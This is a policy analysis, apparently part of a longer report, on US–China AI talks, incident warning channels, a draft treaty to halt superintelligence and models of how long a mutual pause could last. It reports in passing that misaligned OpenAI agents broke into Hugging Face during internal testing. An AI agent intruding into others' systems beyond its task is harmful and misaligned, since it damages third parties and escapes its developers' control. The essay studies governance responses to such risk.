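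The first exchange took place in September, on the weekend before President Xi's state visit to Washington. It was part of the eighth round of trade talks between the two countries, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent spent part of that weekend on the incident channel. Including AI in the trade talks gets it the attention of senior officials, but it also makes it easier for either side to withhold cooperation on AI until it gets concessions on tariffs, chips or rare earths.

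The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and the Chinese statement followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are short and nearly identical. They announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the term in the Chinese statement is AI.

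Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. There seems to be no public record of a separate round of the dialogue that month. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's security risks, but the article doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange they promised. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met, which could have caused a delay, though this is only a guess.

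Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum should be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

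The military agreement is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear launches. However, the Chinese account contains only Xi's general wish that AI remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Its scope depends largely on the meaning of "major", which surely includes a missile strike but may or may not include a cyberattack on a power grid.

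### Which risks are on the agenda

Bessent gave the fullest list of topics in his November speech. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises three: exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and alerting each other to serious incidents. The table adds the items from the summits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports the last item, a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, which is not specific to AI.

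| Item | Public status | Main risk | Also relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Promised in May, absent from the September statements | Misuse | |
| Testing before release | Exchange of practices expected | Loss of control | Misuse |
| Human judgment in command | Exchange of practices expected | Loss of control | Conflict |
| Incident warnings | Channel agreed, procedure unpublished | Loss of control | Conflict |
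| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account | Conflict | Loss of control |
| Military crisis communications | Memorandum agreed but unsigned in September | Conflict | |

Conflict is the best covered of the three classes of risk, with one substantive commitment and two communication lines that could prevent a misunderstanding. Several items address loss of control, but so far they only involve exchanging information, and neither government has promised to make its developers do anything.

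The dialogue covers misuse least. The May protocol was the only item aimed directly at it, and Bessent's November list omits the protocol. It may survive as part of the exchange on testing, since testers check whether models help with weapons as well as whether they misbehave. But the statements mention neither biological weapons nor AI-directed cyberattacks, although a serious cyberattack might count as an incident. Bessent did bring up "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks after Shenzhen, but as a reason for American companies to keep their lead.

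The published agenda also has no item on open weights. This is a large gap, because controlling their publication could raise the ceiling on coverage by up to 0.30, more than anything else considered so far. Without such an item, a protocol against non-state actors would do little about people who download a model.

### What happens when something goes wrong

Some officials and commentators compare the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for a warning, or what a warning would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A working procedure would need at least six steps.

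| Step | Public so far | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| A developer discovers an incident | Nothing | Whether it has to look for incidents |
| The developer tells its government | Nothing | Which agency, and how soon |
| The government decides to send a warning | The incident must be serious and involve its own country's models | How serious, and who decides |
| The warning goes out | A direct channel, used promptly | The sender, the contents and the deadline |
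| The other government receives it | Nothing | Which office, and whether it is always staffed |
| The other government responds | Nothing | Whether it must reply, investigate or hold back from retaliating |

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the early steps matter. The agents got in on 10 July, and OpenAI connected its own alarm to the intrusion on 20 July. Even if the channel had existed and every later step had been instant, Beijing would not have heard until ten days after the attack began, one day before OpenAI told the public.

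The second step could add more delay. American developers have no general federal duty to report AI incidents. California's law requires them to report to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts loss of control as an incident mainly when someone is hurt, so the July incident might not have qualified. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious one. But those rules cover harm to the operator's own systems and might not apply to an agent that breaks into someone else's.

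A threshold for warnings is hard to set. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agents, and if Beijing received a warning about each case, Chinese officials would learn to ignore the channel. A reasonable rule would be to warn when an agent has entered systems in the other country, or when its actions could be mistaken for a state's attack. None of the victims named in the previous section was Chinese, so under that rule the channel might well have gone unused in July.

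The phrase "its models" is also a problem. If a criminal in a third country used a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack an American hospital, the model would be Chinese, but Moonshot and the Chinese government would probably not know about the attack. Each side can only warn the other about incidents that its government or developers can see, and those are mostly incidents inside the developers' own systems.

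Even a prompt warning may not be believed, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. The sender would have to share convincing evidence, such as the agent's logs, which might reveal what the model can do or which software flaws it used. A record of honest warnings about small incidents would help. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for regular contact before a crisis. The other government may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

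The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and had it running ten weeks later. Ten weeks after the September summit, there was no public sign that the AI channel was in operation. Like the AI channel, though, the hotline began without detailed rules. The two powers waited until 1971 to promise that they would notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and try to make the weapon harmless. An equivalent promise for AI would require a government to stop the AI agent as well as report it.

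### Have they bound their own developers?

Both governments showed in 2026 that they can bind the actors under them, as premise 4 requires, when they want to.

In June, Washington withdrew two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks, and in November it stopped Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad. Both measures took effect quickly and without new legislation. But the pre-release testing in Trump's June order is voluntary. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that after the September summit Trump wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance. He said this on the day he and Xi discussed minimum guardrails.

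Beijing has more binding rules, but most of them are about other things. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment, largely about political content, and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Beijing also reportedly directed DeepSeek to adapt V4 to Huawei's chips, and has held up Nvidia chips in Hong Kong. Yet it let Moonshot publish K3's weights four days after British and American testers reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent attacks.

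Suppose the dialogue produced an agreement that every frontier model must pass tests for extreme risks before release. China could add the tests to its existing approval procedure, though that procedure covers services to the public and would need extending to published weights and internal use. The United States would need a new law to impose a general requirement, because withdrawing models one at a time is a clumsy substitute. China would probably find it easier to bind its firms, which is almost the reverse of the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that American firms would be bound while Chinese firms cheat. The institute could still be right about enforcement, because outsiders would find it harder to check whether Chinese officials had applied the tests honestly.

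Premise 4 is therefore fairly accurate about the power both governments have over developers, but it describes their current policy poorly. They have used that power mainly for trade, security competition and, in China, censorship. Neither has required its companies to monitor agents during internal testing, the precaution that would have helped most in July.

A rough figure for the dialogue's present value follows from the coverage sum. Suppose, generously, that the current items would prevent 5% of the misuse risk within the two governments' reach, 10% of the loss-of-control risk and 20% of the conflict risk. The contributions to coverage are then

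0.20 × 0.05 + 0.38 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.084

The dialogue covers about 8% of AI risk, compared with a ceiling of 76%. Doubling every guess raises coverage to only 17%. Conflict accounts for over two fifths of the total, although it has the smallest weight of the three. This is because a promise of restraint and a way to explain accidents are useful to rivals even when neither regulates its companies.

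### Slowing down together

The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to go further and explore pacing the frontier, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models. It points to the July disclosures, after which OpenAI and Anthropic paused training for a while.

Those pauses were voluntary, and a company or country that waits longer than its rivals falls behind. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). An agreement with Beijing could let both countries take more time than either would take alone.

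Pacing could raise coverage much more than anything now on the agenda. If it let the governments prevent 40% of loss-of-control risk instead of 10%, coverage would rise from 0.08 to about 0.20.

Bessent is the most prominent opponent of a general pause, which he rejected because he expected China to keep going. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

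This is a good objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but it matters less for a short one, since a three-week training pause would use up less than a tenth of an eight-month lead. The objection also doesn't apply directly to a pause in which each country stops only while the other does. A mutual pause would preserve the American lead, so Beijing might refuse it or ask for relief from chip controls in return. If Bessent is right that Beijing wants to talk because of the lead, Washington's bargaining position is better now than it would be if China caught up.

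Verification is the harder problem. The number of AI chips in China is uncertain by a factor of almost two, and by the earlier estimate, training a model like DeepSeek's V4 Pro takes only about 4,000 of them for twelve weeks. Inspectors could easily miss a training run of that size. They would be more likely to detect the much larger runs at the frontier, but if the agreement covered only those, Chinese developers could keep catching up with runs below the limit. American negotiators would have to accept that or demand inspections far more intrusive than anything the two governments have discussed in public.

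Other sceptics doubt that the two countries will try. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, so it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together". But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thinks working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy can. The record since September fits Kreps's view better, but it covers only ten weeks, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

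## A treaty led by two countries: how the others would be bound

Several gaps in the two-country argument are in other countries: French and Korean developers, Taiwanese factories, and American chips in Abu Dhabi. A defender of the argument can accept these gaps and reply that Washington and Beijing should agree first and bring in the rest afterwards. Together, the US and China control so much of what a serious AI developer needs that few countries could realistically refuse.

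In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work this out as a draft treaty with commentary. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. They want a halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers know how to build it safely, and they acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet.

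Scher and colleagues don't think two countries would be enough. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A US–China pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Their plan relies on the two powers' ability to recruit or stop everyone else.

### What the draft requires

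An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. Both would have to consent to its decisions, and either could veto proposals from the technical body that runs inspections. Other member countries could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and its own amendments would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed.

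A member that suspects a hidden data centre can request a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Each would also use its intelligence agencies to do its own verification, which may partly make up for blocked inspections.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A model with one billion parameters, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, would reach the lower limit. The upper limit is a hundredth of the usual regulatory threshold of 10²⁶, so it covers far more developers. Mistral's Large 4 took about 16 times the upper limit, and even the UAE's Falcon 180B, from 2023, took nearly four times the limit.

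Anyone with a cluster bigger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the upper training limit. Governments would get 120 days to find and register these clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000, which could pass the limit in 12 days.

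The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, since either would let a developer do more with less hardware.

States that stayed out would have trouble buying AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would normally refuse to sell. If such a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters first.

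Refusing to supply chips would work well against most countries, because almost all of them import their chips. Military threats would be less convincing against countries with nuclear weapons, which include France, where Mistral is based, and Britain, where much of Google DeepMind is, as well as Russia, India and Pakistan. The US and China would have to persuade these governments, which could ask for a lot in return, perhaps including seats on the Council. The draft allows for new seats, but each one adds another veto.

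### Which steps need other countries

| Step | What the two can do alone | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the Council | Everything | Nobody |
| Stop large training runs | Stop nearly all runs at the frontier | France, South Korea and other countries with developers |
| Register existing chips | Register those on their own soil, about 82% of compute | The UAE, Malaysia and other hosts |
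| Track new chips | Track American designs and Chinese production | Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands |
| Restrict research | Restrict their own companies and universities | Britain, France and anywhere else researchers could go |
| Put pressure on holdouts | Impose sanctions and refuse American chips | Other suppliers and trading partners |

Taiwan is the hardest case, because Beijing does not recognise its government but the treaty would have to cover its factories. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but says it considers itself bound by its principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

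Taiwan would have to concede much more under a similar arrangement for chips. The Council could cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, so Beijing would have a say in how much TSMC, Taiwan's most important company, produces. Washington can already restrict who TSMC sells to. Taiwan has reasons to accept this because it depends on American protection, but it would find it much harder to accept Beijing having the same power.

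The Netherlands could no longer decide on ASML's exports alone, since any sale of chipmaking machines, even to another member, would need the consent of both the United States and China. Restrictions on research into better chip production would also hurt the businesses of ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers. The draft compensates these countries mainly by letting them continue to trade and use AI chips under supervision.

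The Gulf states have a stronger incentive to join, because membership would be the only reliable way to keep buying chips. The UAE would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, including any it builds inside mountains to protect military data. The draft allows more limited physical access at sensitive sites, but Washington and Beijing would still need to agree on how much access to allow.

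### Why a pause gets harder to keep

All this assumes that the two leaders keep their own agreement while the others join. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long they might keep it. In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI systems more capable while they continue safety research, but either could secretly keep advancing capabilities.

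At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas and methods that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. This spread closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. A follower that cheated would therefore need 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that had stopped. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

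Gan gives each outcome a value, the same for both countries.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly while the other waits | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, cheating pays, since a country gains 0.7 by advancing while the other waits. Now suppose that monitoring exposes a cheater at an average rate of m times a month, and that the other side has w months in which an answer is still useful. The chance of catching the cheater in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater who is caught ends up in a race, worth 1.0. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

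2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

which works out as m ≥ 0.383 / w. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056.

In general, according to Gan's Proposition 4, cooperation can hold if and only if the monitoring needed to deter both countries costs no more than either gains from cooperating. With these numbers, the window has to be at least 6.9 months. The required chance of catching a cheater is only about one in three, because the loss from being caught is large. Even then, both countries could still race, since each will race if it expects the other to.

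The pause weakens over time because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. It falls below 6.9 months in month 19, and after that neither country would pay for enough monitoring, even though the visible gap between their models has not changed.

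The agreement could last until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never start if monitoring cost twice as much. It also could not start if the follower had as much compute as the leader, because the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months. China's shortage of chips therefore makes a pause easier to sustain, which gives the United States a reason to keep export controls and China a reason to demand their removal.

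Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the exact month means little. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the same example, a follower that secretly passed the frozen frontier would still lose the longer race once the leader restarted. But the general result, that growing compute shortens the time for a response, doesn't depend on these numbers.

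A natural remedy is to stop compute from growing, which the draft treaty's cap on chip production could do. If neither country's compute grew, the follower's catch-up time would stay at somewhat more than 12 months throughout the pause. But the cap depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The United States and China may therefore need other countries' cooperation to carry out their own agreement, even if no other country ever builds a frontier model.

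### When an outsider catches up

Gan's model has no third country. The calculation below adds one, and is an illustration that does not come from the paper.

Suppose the two leaders freeze the frontier, and an outsider has one sixteenth of the compute needed to reach it. This is realistic, since South Korea's planned cluster would have about a thirteenth of the compute xAI owned at the end of 2025. If the outsider's compute doubles every nine months, it catches up after four doublings (2⁴ = 16), which take 36 months.

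Better algorithms shorten this, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year, which halves the requirement every 7.6 months. The two effects add up:

months to catch up = 4 / (1/9 + 1/7.6) ≈ 16

| Outsider's compute | Compute needed to match the frontier | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 9 months | Stays the same | 36 |
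| Doubles every 9 months | Falls threefold a year | 16 |
| Doubles every 9 months | Falls half as fast (1.7-fold a year) | 23 |
| Stays the same | Falls threefold a year | 30 |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Never |

Stopping chip sales to the outsider would delay it from 16 months to 30, and stopping algorithmic progress would delay it to 36. Only doing both would stop it. This supports the research restrictions, which are probably the least popular part of the draft. But research is easier to hide than a large data centre, and one major discovery could undo years of delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A breakthrough of that size would shorten the time in the first row from 36 months to about ten.

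The calculation is based only on compute. An outsider would also need good data and experienced staff, so the real delay could be longer. It could also be shorter, because an outsider could skip much of the work by starting from published weights such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

An outsider would also weaken the bargain between the two leaders. In Gan's example, the risk of catastrophe while both pause is 10%. Suppose a third country's progress raises it to 15% and the values of the other three outcomes stay the same. Pausing is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 to 9.8 months. The agreement would last about eight months instead of 19.

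The coverage sum gives a similar result. Suppose a pause by the two leaders prevented 80% of the loss-of-control risk within their reach, and the guesses for misuse and conflict stayed the same as for the present dialogue. Coverage would then rise from 0.08 to 0.35. Adding every other country at the start would raise it only to 0.38. But if the others were left out, most of the gain would disappear once one of them reached the level where the leaders had paused and continued past it.

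### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows that two rivals can draft a treaty that nearly every country joins. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger promises of help with civilian nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

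India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Four failures in more than half a century is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, because other states can deter a new nuclear power. Scher and colleagues would need a better record for AI, because they think a single superintelligence built by a state outside the AI agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

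The draft is fairer than the NPT in that its training limits also apply to the United States and China, whereas the NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. But its decision-making process is less fair, since the two powers can change the rules for everyone else.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works well for chips, which are expensive physical objects made in a handful of factories, but not for models. IAEA inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, and a shortfall suggests that someone has diverted it. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so there would be no shortfall to detect. The compute needed for a given AI ability also falls every year, while a bomb needs roughly as much uranium or plutonium as it did in 1970. A limit on training compute would therefore have to keep falling too, unless the research restrictions stopped that decline.

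Models that are already public are the largest gap. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using published weights, so their draft bans only large amounts of further training. A user would have to run the full Kimi K3 in a declared building, because it needs more memory than 16 H100s have, but GLM-5.3 fits on three. Even in a declared building, inspectors would be checking whether the chips were training a model or running one, which wouldn't reveal that a user was planning a cyberattack.

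The treaty would therefore do little about misuse of today's models. It would also miss some accidents inside developers, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing models it had already trained. It would mainly address the risk of losing control of systems that nobody has trained yet.

### How terms could spread

Washington and Beijing each have a grouping through which they could recruit other countries. The American one, Pax Silica, is meant to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. It had seven signatories at its launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026, according to the American think tank ITIF (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the Netherlands and the UAE among the founders and Taiwan as a guest, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announces that the EU signed in June. South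 Korea is also a member, so Pax Silica includes nearly every country besides the US and China that chip tracking would need.

Pax Silica's aims, however, are a poor fit for such a treaty. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but notes criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused. A separate AI statement commits its 35 signatory countries to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Washington would have to ask governments that joined to gain investment and chips for help in limiting both.

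China's grouping is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Malaysia and Brazil among WAICO's members. Malaysia is a known route for smuggled chips, and Beijing has more influence than Washington over several of the members, including Iran, which threatened Stargate UAE. But WAICO's priorities are training, technical cooperation and support for the UN's work. It also encourages members to build open-source AI together, which would conflict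 with any limit on publishing model weights.

The two groupings partly complement each other, since Washington could bring in the chip suppliers and Beijing could bring in some of the states most likely to hold out. But together they include only about 60 countries, not counting EU members covered by the Commission's signature, and neither can enforce limits on AI.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a much smaller effort. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promised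 alerts could still help countries in Australia's position, because two of the leading American developers made the promise without waiting for the US government.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for AI risks backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). At WAICO's launch, he had said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

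| Route | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Most of the chip suppliers, and the UAE | China, and any aim of limiting AI |
| WAICO | Russia, Iran and many developing countries | The United States, most chip suppliers, and any limits |
| Paris Call | Promises from leading American developers | Both powers, and any enforcement |
| UN framework | An invitation to every country | An agreed text, and a way to force the major powers to comply |

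Two countries can still lead a treaty that goes through the UN. The NPT began as a text from two rivals and went through a wider committee before the General Assembly endorsed it in 1968. This suggests that more countries would join a US–China text through the UN than through either power's own grouping, provided they could change it. The draft treaty gives other countries little say over amendments, which would probably make them slower to join.

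The NPT took about two and a half years to go from the two identical drafts to a treaty in force. If an AI treaty took as long, and the two leaders froze the frontier when they published their text, the outsider in the calculation above could catch up more than a year before the treaty applied to anyone else. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence that avoids much of this problem. The two powers would begin with joint declarations and exchanges of information, and other countries would join before the training ban took effect.
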